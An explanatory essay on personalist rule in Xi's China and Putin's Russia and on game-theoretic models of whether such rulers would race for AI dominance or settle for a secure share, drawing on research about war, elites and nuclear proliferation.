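# Personalized power in China and Russia and their leaders' stated aims for AI

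## Personalized rule and why a ruler's interests can differ from a country's

A leader who personally controls a state might accept a secure share of the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI), or he might gamble on dominating the technology. His choice depends partly on what he himself stands to win or lose. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, and Vladimir Putin has led Russia since the end of 1999, including four years as prime minister. Each has more personal control over his state than his recent predecessors did, and each has said publicly what he thinks AI is for. Neither faces an election he could lose, so the interests that matter most are those of the ruler and the elites around him, meaning the officials, officers and business figures whose support he needs and who could in principle punish or remove him.

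A ruler's interests can differ from his country's, although people often talk about what "China" or "Russia" wants as though they were the same. Economic growth is one area where researchers have looked for a difference. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares annual growth rates in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Democracies averaged 2.4 percent a year. Autocracies with working institutions, such as a ruling party that constrains its leader, averaged 2.31 percent, and autocracies in which one person or a small elite holds power averaged 1.37 percent. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years makes a country 64 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. The pattern largely held when the researchers adjusted for each country's fixed traits, worldwide shocks and recent income, though they acknowledge that regressions across countries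 are weak evidence of cause. One mechanism they propose is that a ruler who depends on a narrow circle can stay in office by giving its members favors, while the country falls behind because he neglects the schools and roads that everyone else needs.

### What personalist rule is

Under personalist rule, or personalism, one leader, rather than a party, an army or the law, controls appointments, policy and the security forces. The American political scientist Barbara Geddes made it a category of its own in 1999, alongside military and party regimes, and later added monarchies. Carl Henrik Knutsen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, explains the differences in Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*. Under military rule, several generals or colonels govern together. In a traditional communist state, members of the party elite share power; Vietnam and Cuba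 come closest today. An absolute monarch, as in Saudi Arabia, holds total power through the crown. A personalist ruler may be a general, a party secretary or an elected president, but the institution behind his title can no longer stop him.

These categories can miss gradual change. In Geddes's original scheme, a regime kept one label for its whole life, even if a party regime slowly came under one man's control. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* also recounts the political scientist Milan Svolik's criticism that the categories overlap because each captures a different aspect of a regime. China, for example, is organized as a party regime, but that label does not show how much the party can restrain its leader.

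Many researchers now treat personalism as a matter of degree. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* uses dozens of features of dictatorships to estimate party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions, each of which can rise or fall over time. All three are statistically distinct from the usual democracy scores, so a country can become much more personalist while its democracy score barely changes. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) add that personalization, the gradual gathering of authority in one person, does not have to end in fully personalist rule.

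### How political scientists measure it

The measure in widest use comes from Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who set it out in their 2018 book *How Dictatorships Work*. They define personalism as the dictator's "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". In other dictatorships the military high command or the party's executive committee can veto the leader, and the measure is meant to capture how far he has escaped them. For each autocracy in each year, they record whether eight statements hold. Four concern civilian office and the ruling party:

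- Access to high office depends on personal loyalty to the leader.
- The leader created a new support party after he took power.
- The leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee.
- That committee does not exist, or it simply approves his decisions.

The other four concern the security forces:

- The leader personally controls the security apparatus.
- He promotes officers loyal to himself or his support group, or forces other officers to retire.
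- He has created a paramilitary unit, a presidential guard or a new security force loyal to himself.
- He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

Wright combined the eight indicators using an item response model, which test designers also use to infer a student's ability from exam answers. Unlike a simple count of yeses, the model allows some indicators to be more informative than others. For indicator *j*, it sets the probability of a yes at 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the leader's hidden level of personalism in that year. For each indicator, *b* is the level of personalism at which a yes is as likely as a no, and *a* is how sharply the indicator separates more personalist leaders from less personalist ones. The model estimates θ, *a* and *b* from the pattern of answers and produces a score between 0 and 1 for every leader and year.

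Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the scores to trace how dictators gather power. Personalism usually rises fast in a leader's first years and slows after about twenty. Some of the rise probably occurs because leaders who fail to gather power are more likely to lose office early and drop out of the averages for later years. New dictators tend to focus on the military more than on the party or civilian institutions. The average leader in the data lasted 8.81 years, and half left office within five. Xi and Putin have both ruled far longer.

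Personalism has also become more common. *How Personalist Politics is Changing Democracies* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that personalist regimes made up 23 percent of autocracies in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010.

### Where the measures place China and Russia

The yearly scores stop in 2010, two years before Xi took over the Communist Party, and leave out most of Putin's time in power. The follow-up index in *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) runs from 1991 to 2020 but covers only democracies.

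The same three scholars applied the eight indicators to Xi informally in 2018, just after China dropped its limit on presidential terms. In Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*, they concluded that he had not yet become a personalist dictator but was moving closer. Personal loyalty to Xi decided who reached high office, and he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had no security force loyal to him alone, and he had risen through an existing party in which competence still counted toward promotion. Putin, by contrast, had his own National Guard and headed no party, and his support rested on financial rewards that he handed out through personal relationships.

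That assessment of Xi is now eight years old, and most later observers go further. Science Norway, drawing on Knutsen, lists China and Russia as personalist dictatorships. Blattman and colleagues write that Xi and Putin have systematically removed institutional checks, though they note that Russia's autocracy was never as institutionalized as China's. In *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders*, Nye (2026) interprets Xi's removal of officials he had promoted as part of a drive toward personalist dictatorship. These informed judgments deserve some weight, but they are not new scores on the eight indicators.

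The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which is based in Sweden and relies on about 3,500 country experts, has more recent data on a related measure, a presidentialism index that runs to 2025. According to Our World in Data's *Presidentialism index* (2026), it estimates how far a country's legislature, courts, election authorities and other oversight bodies fail to constrain the executive. The index suits Russia better than China, where the most important checks on a leader used to come from within the party. For Russia, *An index of personal power* shows that constraints on the executive grew until Putin took office and then began to shrink.

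V-Dem also tracks how far a government portrays its leader as extraordinarily gifted. *China's 'Historical Resolution' celebrating Xi Jinping* (Jadeja 2022) reports that by 2017 China's score on this indicator was close to its level under Mao Zedong, and *The Rise of Personalism in Russia* (Bederke 2020) reports that Russia's score rose under Putin. Such praise often accompanies personal power, but a leader can have a great deal of one without the other.

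Russia clearly fits the description of personalist rule. China has moved a long way toward it and has probably since crossed the 2018 threshold, although Xi still rules through a large, functioning party organization. Precise scores for either leader are unreliable.

### Why a citizen might take the sure share and a ruler might not

Suppose AI could make a country much richer, and one of its citizens lives on $20,000 a year. Doubling her income to $40,000 might pay for a doctor, a warm home and some savings. Doubling it again, to $80,000, would take twice as many extra dollars and buy things she needs less. Say the first doubling adds 10 points of wellbeing and the second adds 6. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, because each extra dollar adds less wellbeing than the one before.

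Suppose she can either have $40,000 for certain or toss a coin that gives her $80,000 if she wins and her old $20,000 if she loses. The toss pays more on average, $50,000, but it is worth only 8 points to her (half of 16), while the certain $40,000 is worth 10. The choice would be even easier if the certain offer were $50,000, which includes half of the possible gain. Economists often assume a gentler curve on which every doubling is worth the same. On that curve she would be indifferent between the toss and a certain $40,000, but she would still prefer a certain $50,000 to the toss.

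If rulers cared only about consumption, they ought to be even more cautious than she is, because someone with several palaces gains very little from another. But rulers also care about things that are harder to divide than money.

Rank is the clearest example, because if two rival states both double their wealth, neither ruler rises in rank. A ruler who wants above all to be first may see a guaranteed half share as not much better than second place. If he values dominance at 100 points, a guaranteed half share at 30 and defeat at 0, then an even chance of dominance or defeat is worth 50 to him, so he gambles. Wanting a place in history can lead a ruler to the same choice, at least if he thinks historians remember winners.

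The effect of a ruler's concern for his office and personal security is harder to predict. A ruler who loses office may also lose his freedom or his life, and his allies may fall with him. Knutsen puts the chance that a personalist regime collapses once its leader dies or is removed at more than 50 percent. This gives him a strong reason to avoid any gamble that could remove him from power. If defeat in the example is worth −100 instead of 0, the expected value of the coin toss drops from 50 points to 0, well below the 30 he could have had for certain. But the same fear can make him more willing to gamble if he believes that a rival with superior AI would use it to overthrow him, because he would then not see the "secure" share as secure.

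A ruler's choice also depends on how much of the harm from failure falls on him. Blattman and colleagues note that unconstrained autocrats arguably bear less of the harm from war and may get more of the gains, a gap known as political bias. An argument for sharing that persuades a citizen may therefore not persuade her ruler, so we shouldn't infer his choice from her preferences. Nor should we assume that every strongman is a gambler, because some have a great deal to lose, which is why the example includes the −100.

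### Racing, settling and the distance to the frontier

Racing here means pursuing dominance in AI, a lead large enough to let one state impose terms on the others, while accepting the risk of losing or of disaster. Settling means accepting limits on the development or use of AI in return for a secure share of its benefits. A state that builds AI quickly is not necessarily racing. It may invest heavily for growth, or to get better terms in a later bargain.

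As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's best models are some months behind, but they lead the world among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Russia's developers are far behind both the American and Chinese developers. Xi could plausibly imagine winning an AI race, while Putin would need a partner or a lot of luck.

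### What a ruler's words are worth

Much of the evidence about what Xi and Putin want comes from their speeches. Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world is mostly cheap talk, meaning a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it is false. So is a promise at a summit to share the technology with everyone. Such statements can be sincere, but a ruler who meant the opposite could have said the same words.

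A costly signal is an act that would harm a leader more than it helped him if he lacked the intention he states. For example, a ruler might promise to respect a limit on AI training and invite foreign inspectors into his data centers, earning goodwill worth 10 points to him. If he means to keep the promise, he loses some secrecy, worth 4 points. If he means to cheat, the inspectors would expose him, and he would lose 15 points. Only the honest ruler gains by inviting them, so the invitation gives outsiders evidence of his intentions that the promise alone did not.

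Personal power makes a leader's ordinary promises less informative. In many states, a leader who breaks his word faces consequences at home, and foreigners know this. Speaking to Gultasli in *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, Frantz argued that without such constraints, each side struggles to identify the other's real red lines, which raises the risk of miscalculation.

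Where careers depend on loyalty, officials have good reason to treat the ruler's words as instructions, and they tend to direct money and staff accordingly. An address by Xi to the party leadership on AI is therefore better evidence of his plans than an address to a foreign audience, and the resulting budget is better evidence still. Even a budget is ambiguous, since a ruler who planned to race and one who planned to bargain from strength might both begin by ordering the same data centers.

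## How a ruler weighs racing against settling

Racing for dominance in AI is expensive and may end in defeat, so a ruler who is offered a decent share would seem to have good reason to accept it. Political scientists have similarly asked why countries go to war when they could settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that war is destructive and risky, so rational states ought to be able to find a settlement they all prefer to fighting. If two countries each expect to end up with half of a disputed province after a war, they could split it now and spare their soldiers' lives. Countries sometimes fight anyway, so something must prevent them from reaching a settlement.

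The leader may be one obstacle to a deal, because he could gain from a war that is bad for his country. In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli (2007) worked out when this is enough to prevent a deal.

### Political bias

In Jackson and Morelli's model, two countries may go to war. War costs each of them part of its wealth whoever wins, and the winner also takes part of the loser's wealth. A leader's political bias is the share of the gains he would receive divided by the share of the losses he would bear. A leader who would get 3 percent of the spoils but has only 1 percent of his country's wealth at stake has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs the war as the country as a whole would. The gains don't have to be money, and they mention personal recognition and power.

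If no deal is available, a leader wants war when

bias × chance of winning × spoils > cost of the war + chance of losing × what the victor would take.

In one of their examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War would cost each side 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. An unbiased leader expects to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the 10 that war costs plus half of 40), so he prefers peace. A leader with a bias of 3 triples the expected gain to 60, which exceeds the loss of 30, so he wants to fight, as would a leader with any bias above 1.5.

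Now suppose that the countries can pay each other to keep the peace and that their promises are binding. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased, with a bias of 1, a payment of exactly 10 prevents the war. The unbiased leader will pay up to 10 because he expects a net loss of 10 from fighting. The biased leader values the 10 at 30, which equals the gain he expected from the war.

If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment between them can prevent war. Each prefers war to peace by 30 points, and paying the other would make peace even less attractive to him. They fight even though both know the odds and trust each other's promises.

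Two unbiased leaders, meaning leaders who weigh gains and losses as their countries do, can always find a payment that avoids war if their promises are binding. War destroys wealth, so peace leaves more for them to divide. When promises aren't binding, even unbiased leaders may end up fighting, which is known as the commitment problem.

*The Reasons for Wars* (2009), a later survey by the same two economists, lists political bias as one of five reasons why bargaining fails. The others are hidden information, unenforceable promises, goods that the parties can't divide, and disputes among three or more parties in which some coalition would prefer to break any deal. Inspections can reduce the problem of hidden information, and enforceable treaties can reduce the problem of unreliable promises. Neither helps much when a leader understands the deal, trusts it, and would still rather fight.

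Bias can also fall below 1. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may give the losses more weight than his citizens do, which makes him more cautious than they are. So a leader's bias depends partly on what other people would do to him if he failed.

A country can even benefit from a biased leader. In the example with the payment of 10, the aggressive leader's country gets the money without a war. This makes aggressive talk hard to interpret, since a ruler who wants a bigger share has good reason to appear to want everything. A decade without war is not very reassuring either, because *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, finds that war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay.

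### An illustration with numbers

In Jackson and Morelli's model, the leader values every extra dollar equally, and a single ratio combines his hopes of glory with his fear of punishment. The illustrative model below separates these two motives to show how each affects a contest over AI. Its numbers are invented.

Say that AI produces benefits worth 100, which two rival states will divide. A ruler who settles gets a share *s* for his country. If he races, he gets *w* with probability *p* and *l* with probability 1 − *p*. He values these shares by their natural logarithm (ln), so every doubling is worth the same to him. Three more terms apply to him personally:

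- *B* is his private prize for dominance, such as glory, rank or a place in history.
- *D* is the penalty he expects from elites if he races and loses.
- *S* is the penalty he expects from elites if he settles, perhaps because they see it as surrender.

Each penalty is an expected penalty, the severity of a punishment multiplied by its likelihood. A 10% chance of a very harsh punishment can count as much as a 50% chance of a mild one.

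Settling is worth ln *s* − *S* to him. Winning a race is worth ln *w* + *B*, and losing one is worth ln *l* − *D*. He races if

*p*(ln *w* + *B*) + (1 − *p*)(ln *l* − *D*) > ln *s* − *S*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the chance of winning above which he races:

*p\** = (ln *s* − ln *l* + *D* − *S*) / (ln *w* − ln *l* + *B* + *D*).

Suppose the settlement is an even split (*s* = 50), and the winner of a race gets 90 while the loser gets 10. For a citizen with no private prize and no elites to fear, *B*, *D* and *S* are all zero, so the threshold chance of winning is ln 5 / ln 9, or about 0.73. A race with even odds would give her country 50 on average, the same as the settlement, but diminishing marginal utility makes her want much better odds before racing.

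| Who decides | *B* | *D* | *S* | Races if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| A ruler with a private prize and no elites to fear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The same ruler, if elites punish defeat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| The same ruler, if elites punish settling | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| The same ruler, if elites punish both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |

A private prize of 1 is large. On a logarithmic scale, it is worth as much to the ruler as multiplying his country's share by about 2.7. It lowers his threshold to 0.50, the same as for someone who cared only about the average outcome, so it almost exactly cancels the caution that diminishing marginal utility gives the citizen.

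### When elites hold a ruler back and when they push him

A ruler without strong elites around him will be more reckless, as people often assume, if strong elites would have punished him for losing. In the example, removing the elites' power lowers his threshold from 0.62 to 0.50, so he will race at worse odds.

But suppose that the elites are generals and security officials who regard any limit on their country's AI as a humiliation. While they can punish the ruler for settling, he races even with only a one-in-five chance of winning. If he purges them, the chance of winning he needs before he races rises from 0.19 to 0.50, and he can accept a deal that they would have made too dangerous for him. Personalist rule can therefore favor either racing or settling, depending on which choice the elites would have punished.

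Most elites would probably dislike both defeat and surrender. If they punish the two equally, the ruler in the example becomes more willing to race, and his threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.38. This happens because he faces the penalty for settling, *S*, whenever he settles, but faces the penalty for defeat, *D*, only if he races and loses. Elites restrain him on balance only if *S* is less than *D* multiplied by (1 − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is his threshold when he has no elites to fear. With *p*₀ at 0.50, the penalty for settling must be less than about half the penalty for defeat.

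*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models leaders who care only about staying in office and who stay if more than half of their supporters back them. A better outcome in an international dispute makes each supporter more likely to back the leader. A slightly better outcome greatly improves a leader's chances of staying if he is close to losing his majority, but barely changes them if his support is far above that point.

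Suppose a leader has 200 supporters, outcomes run from 0 to 1, and each supporter backs him with a probability equal to the outcome. Under Goemans and Fey's formula, a leader who accepts a certain outcome of 0.4 has about an 8 percent chance of keeping his job. An even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6, which has the same average, raises his chance to about 46 percent. But if the certain outcome is 0.6, an even gamble between 0.4 and 0.8 lowers his chance from 92 percent to about 54 percent.

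This challenges the logarithmic curve, under which a ruler without a private prize is cautious at every level. A ruler whose job depends on the result may be cautious when the available deal is good enough to keep him in power and gamble when it isn't, even if he is not vain and doesn't enjoy risk.

Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders had become pessimistic about winning the First World War. They had refused political reforms that might have satisfied the working classes, and hoped instead to reward them with conquered land and payments from defeated enemies. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned against an "insufficient peace" that would bring the people nothing but higher taxes and might bring down the monarchy. On January 9, 1917, the leadership chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States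 into the war. The United States did enter the war, and Germany lost. Britain's leaders had less at stake in the terms of peace because they were willing to give more people the vote.

The German case supports the idea that fear of a bad settlement can drive leaders to a desperate gamble. But it is a single case that Goemans and Fey chose to trace their mechanism, which is a weaker test than comparing many leaders. The German leaders feared revolution from below as well as punishment by other elites, and a modern ruler might face both threats.

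How bad a settlement is for a leader may depend on how fair it looks. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager used a survey experiment to test how compromise, war and a foreign government's rhetoric affect approval of a president. They found that in certain conflicts, a president who wanted to maximize his approval would prefer an equal division of the disputed goods and would take risks to avoid a smaller share. Aggressive rhetoric from the foreign leader made compromise less valuable to the president and war more valuable.

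Xi and Putin do not depend on voters in this way, and their elites may not think like survey respondents. But if elites have even some of the same instinct, *S* will rise as *s* falls, so a low offer will make racing more attractive in two ways. Cutting the settlement in the example from 50 to 30 lowers the threshold for a ruler with a private prize of 1 from 0.50 to 0.34. If the lower share also makes elites angry enough to raise *S* from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 0.03, and he will race even with almost no chance of winning. Foreign leaders who boast about beating him could have a similar effect.

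### Whether the appetite for power runs out

The example depends heavily on the private prize *B*, so it matters whether rulers want dominance for its own sake. Some evidence suggests that people in general like being in charge. *Allure of Power* (2025) cites several experiments in which people wanted the right to make a decision even when it did not earn them more. But people who want some power do not necessarily want ever more of it.

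Two lines of psychological research suggest that the appetite for power can be satisfied. In *Power and Choice*, Inesi and colleagues (2011) proposed that power over others and choices of one's own serve the same need for control, so people who have enough of one want less of the other. Lammers and colleagues (2016) ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India to separate two benefits of power, autonomy (freedom from other people's control) and influence over others. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for more power, while gaining influence did not.

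If rulers are like this, a settlement that left a ruler secure from foreign interference could give him much of what he wanted from dominance. Suppose dominance brings him a private prize worth 1 and a secure share brings him one worth 0.7. His threshold then rises from 0.50 to 0.72, almost the same as the citizen's, because only the part of the prize that requires dominance matters.

The same reasoning applies to power at home. The careers organization 80,000 Hours warns in *AI-enabled power grabs* that political leaders could use advanced AI to entrench themselves, and that military AI built to follow orders unscrupulously would remove the check that soldiers provide by refusing. Any ruler who fears a coup would value such AI, but he doesn't have to dominate the world's AI to get it. A ruler who settles could use his share in the same way, unless the agreement forbade it, so better control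 at home is often an argument for settling. It favors racing only if he thinks the deal would deny him the technology, or that a foreign rival would use better AI to undermine him.

The psychology deserves only limited weight, though, because none of these experiments studied rulers, and people who fight their way to the top of an autocracy probably want power more than most. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* distinguishes powerholders whose wants have diminishing returns from those whose wants are linear in resources, so the thousandth unit is worth as much to them as the first. A ruler of the second kind would value an increase from 50 to 90 as much as he would regret a fall from 50 to 10. He would race whenever his chance of winning was above 0.50, even with no private prize.

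### The odds for a country that is behind

For a country that is behind in AI, as China and Russia are, even a large private prize may not be enough to make its ruler race. A ruler with a prize of 1 needs better than even odds. If his chance of winning were 0.4, the prize would have to be about 1.8 for him to race. If his chance were 0.2, it would have to be about 5.9, as valuable to him as multiplying his country's share roughly 350 times, and very few people want anything that much.

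Jackson and Morelli's model has the same feature. They show that a weak country can be the aggressor if its leader is biased enough, but the bias he needs grows quickly as his chance of winning falls. In their example, where each side has wealth of 100, the required bias rises from 1.5 when the chance is even to 5.25 when it is one in five.

If a ruler has a one-in-five chance of winning, a penalty for settling (*S*) of about 1.2 makes him race even if he cares nothing for glory. So for a ruler who is behind, his elites' attitude to a deal probably matters more than his own ambition.

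A weaker state might never get an even split. Suppose it gets 26 instead, its average payoff from racing with a 0.2 chance of winning. A ruler with a private prize of 1 then has a threshold of 0.30, so he still settles. But the margin is much smaller, and a penalty of about a third of a unit for settling would be enough to make him race.

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall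 up to nine months behind, as the United States tightened controls on chip exports and American companies cracked down on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

None of these figures measures the probability of winning. A small gap on today's tests could hide a large disadvantage in chips, and a nine-month gap could matter a lot or a little depending on how fast the leader is moving. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives one reason to rate China's chances more highly: it has dozens of strong developers, while the United States relies on three.

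tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, give a reason to rate them lower. Some of China's capability is homegrown, but some comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A country that gets ahead partly by copying may find it easier to stay close than to overtake, because there is less to copy once it is in front. On balance, a chance well below one half seems more plausible for China than one above it, and Russia's chance on its own must be close to zero.

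These odds also depend on what the leading country does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause, where pausing is safer but slower. When the two are close, each may race for fear that the other will get there first. When one is further ahead, it may pause for safety while the other keeps going in the hope of overtaking it. A Chinese ruler with no chance in an open race might therefore like his odds much better if only the Americans slowed down. He would lose that opportunity if both countries had to slow down together.

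### Whether AI will have one winner

The example gives 90 to the winner and 10 to the loser, but the benefits of AI might be divided differently. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, of the research institute RAND, models two economies competing over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The leader's better technology is used more widely, which produces experience and money for further investment. But the follower can imitate the technology, and the leader can add new capital only so fast.

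Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about how strong these forces are. In some the follower caught up, and in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. Reinvested profits could be enough to produce lasting dominance, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that its owners can control it, so the results are better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely.

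A race is worth much less if followers tend to catch up. Suppose the winner ends up with 60 and the loser with 40. The citizen's threshold falls from 0.73 to 0.55 because losing no longer hurts her much, but she also has little to gain by racing. A ruler who wanted to impose terms on other states couldn't, and most of his private prize would disappear.

The exception is a ruler who wants the glory of coming first, which he can have without dominance. With a private prize of 1 and only 60 or 40 at stake, his threshold falls to 0.16. Vanity has the most influence when the loser gives up little. Such a contest would waste money, but it would be far less dangerous than one in which the loser has to accept the winner's terms.

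Nobody yet knows what kind of contest AI will be, so rulers have to act on what they believe. Sytsma finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. A ruler who accepts that has a reason to spend heavily on AI now, even if he would be happy with a secure share. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes it easier for both states to pause, so a ruler who expects followers to catch up should be easier to persuade to make a deal.

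A risk of catastrophe for everyone raises the ruler's threshold for racing if his own restraint would reduce that risk. But if his rival would run the same risk regardless, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it cancels out of the ruler's decision, because he faces it whether he races or settles.

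## What research on other personalist rulers has found

Whether a ruler races or settles under the threshold formula depends on the numbers used, so it helps to look at how personalist rulers have behaved. No rulers have yet completed a race for AI, but political scientists have compared how different kinds of autocrats behave over wars, nuclear weapons and treaties. Most of the rulers they studied ran smaller countries than China or Russia, and nearly all the data come from before Xi took power.

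### Who starts conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted autocracies by whether elites can punish the leader and whether the people who matter in the regime are civilians or soldiers. That gives four types:

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Elites can punish the leader | Machine | Junta |
| Elites cannot punish the leader | Boss | Strongman |

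Weeks built her categories from Geddes's original data, which cover 1946 to 1999. She then compared how often each type started militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Weeks expected machines to be the most cautious, because senior party officials can remove a leader who blunders into a losing war and tend to be skeptical of using force. Officers in a junta can also remove a leader, but their training makes them more likely to see threats abroad and to think that force works. Nobody can reliably stop a boss or a strongman, and she argues that people who reach that position tend to be unusually ambitious and violent. She found large differences among autocracies, and machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

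In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks examined the argument through cases including Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Stalin's Soviet Union, the Argentine junta that fought over the Falklands, and communist North Vietnam. Some of the leaders faced punishment at home for failures abroad, while others could survive all but the most serious military defeats. For a ruler like the latter, the penalty for losing a race (*D* in the formula) would be small unless the loss was catastrophic.

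The finding that military regimes start more conflicts has held up less well than the finding about personal power. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, points out that countries with hostile neighbors and contested borders build large armies, which are well placed to take over governments. Dangerous surroundings could therefore produce both military rule and frequent conflict, even if military rule doesn't make a country aggressive. When Kim controlled for territorial rivalries, the link between military regimes and starting conflicts disappeared. This was true whether he counted all militarized disputes, only those in which a state used force, or international crises from a separate dataset.

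Civilian personalist regimes, or bosses, were the most belligerent type in Kim's analysis. He also found that territorial threats make military rule more likely but do not have the same effect on other kinds of autocracy, which makes it harder to attribute the bosses' belligerence to threats from their neighbors.

Not everyone agrees that limits on the leader matter. According to Kim, Brian Lai and Dan Slater (2006) argued that the important difference is whether a regime rests on an army or on a ruling party. They thought that regimes without a strong party have trouble controlling society, so their leaders start conflicts to rally support. If Lai and Slater are right, Xi's personal power should make little difference to China's behavior as long as the Communist Party still works. Weeks replied that the domestic crises that might tempt a leader into such a war are too rare to explain much.

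A roundtable on Weeks's book, published by the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF), raised further problems. Alex Weisiger noted that some dictatorships, such as the Persian Gulf monarchies, do not fit her types easily, and that something outside the theory, such as communist ideology, might explain her results. The point about ideology matters for China, because a communist party still has its ideology after it loses power over its leader. H. E. Goemans objected that the theory covers only one state at a time, although whether a dispute begins also depends on the other state's actions. A foreign government that knows a ruler is reckless might give way to him early, or arm against him.

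### When fear makes a ruler fight

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Debs and Goemans offer an explanation of why some autocrats fight more than others, based on what happens to leaders after they lose power. They argue that a leader is more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on his hold on office and when losing office would not be very unpleasant. A prime minister who loses office can retire, but a dictator may be imprisoned or shot.

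One study divided autocracies into civilian, military and monarchical ones and compared their involvement in wars. Dictators of all three kinds were more likely than democratic leaders to have their political survival depend on a war's outcome, with no significant difference among the three. But military dictators and monarchs were more likely than civilian dictators to die or be imprisoned after losing power, and their countries were more often at war.

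Debs and Goemans's result is somewhat at odds with Kim's finding that monarchies are the most peaceful autocracies. The two studies use different lists of regimes and different outcomes, and a country can be involved in a war it did not start. Debs and Goemans's categories also do not separate personalist rulers from constrained ones. Xi and Putin would probably both count as civilian dictators, the group with milder fates on average, but that group includes many party leaders who retired under rules that Xi and Putin have since set aside in their own countries.

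Goemans and Fey's model showed why a leader who could not survive a bad settlement may gamble instead. The fate that awaits him after he loses office affects how strongly he prefers one choice to the other. Consider two rulers, with invented numbers, who each have an even chance of winning a war:

- A secure ruler has a 2 percent chance of losing office if he makes a concession. If he fights, he has a 2 percent chance of losing office after a victory and a 40 percent chance after a defeat, or 21 percent on average.
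- An insecure ruler has a 50 percent chance of losing office if he makes a concession, because his supporters already doubt him. If he fights, his chance is 10 percent after a victory and 60 percent after a defeat, or 35 percent on average.

If a deposed ruler retires to a villa and loses 10 points, the secure ruler prefers peace by 1.9 points and the insecure ruler prefers war by 1.5. If a deposed ruler instead dies in prison and loses 100 points, those margins grow to 19 and 15. If war also lowers each ruler's score by 5 points for other reasons, the insecure ruler will fight only when being deposed would mean dying in prison.

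So a harsher fate pushes a ruler further toward whichever choice already looked safer for his job, making a secure autocrat more careful and a threatened one more desperate. In the threshold formula, a harsher fate increases both *D* and *S*. For the ruler with a private prize of 1, tripling the penalties raises the threshold from 0.62 to 0.74 if elites punish only defeat, but lowers it from 0.38 to 0.26 if they punish defeat and settling equally.

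How firmly Xi and Putin hold office may therefore matter as much for AI as how much power they have. A failed war or a financial crisis could lead a ruler to race when he would otherwise have settled.

### Which rulers seek nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for AI in this research. Like advanced AI, they took years of expensive scientific work and offered prestige as well as power. Earlier researchers had repeatedly found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek them. In *Making it Personal*, a 2012 draft of an article published in 2014, Way and Weeks argued that this was because those researchers had grouped all autocracies together.

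Way and Weeks examined countries from 1946 to 2009, dropping each country once it had acquired a nuclear weapon. Historians disagree about when some nuclear programs began and whether others were serious, so they ran each analysis with two lists of programs, one by Singh and Way and one by Jo and Gartzke. They measured personalism with eight questions from Geddes's data, similar to those in the later index.

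| | Singh and Way's list | Jo and Gartzke's list |
|---|---|---|
| Years in which personalist regimes pursued nuclear weapons | 7% | 5.4% |
| Years in which other regimes did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes relative to others, with controls | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Number of programs started | 17 | 15 |

The third row compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If the odds were 4.95 times as high, a 2.1 percent chance would become about 9.6 percent. These figures come from the version of the model that excludes countries with economies too small to support a program and adjusts for the number of neighbors, material and military resources, and income per person.

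Because threatened countries want better weapons, Way and Weeks adjusted for the number of neighboring countries, which a dictator cannot easily change. They did not use past conflicts in their main analysis because personalist rulers get into more of them, so adjusting for conflicts could hide part of the effect of personalism itself. Personalism still mattered when they added rivalries and past disputes as a check, and when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya, one at a time.

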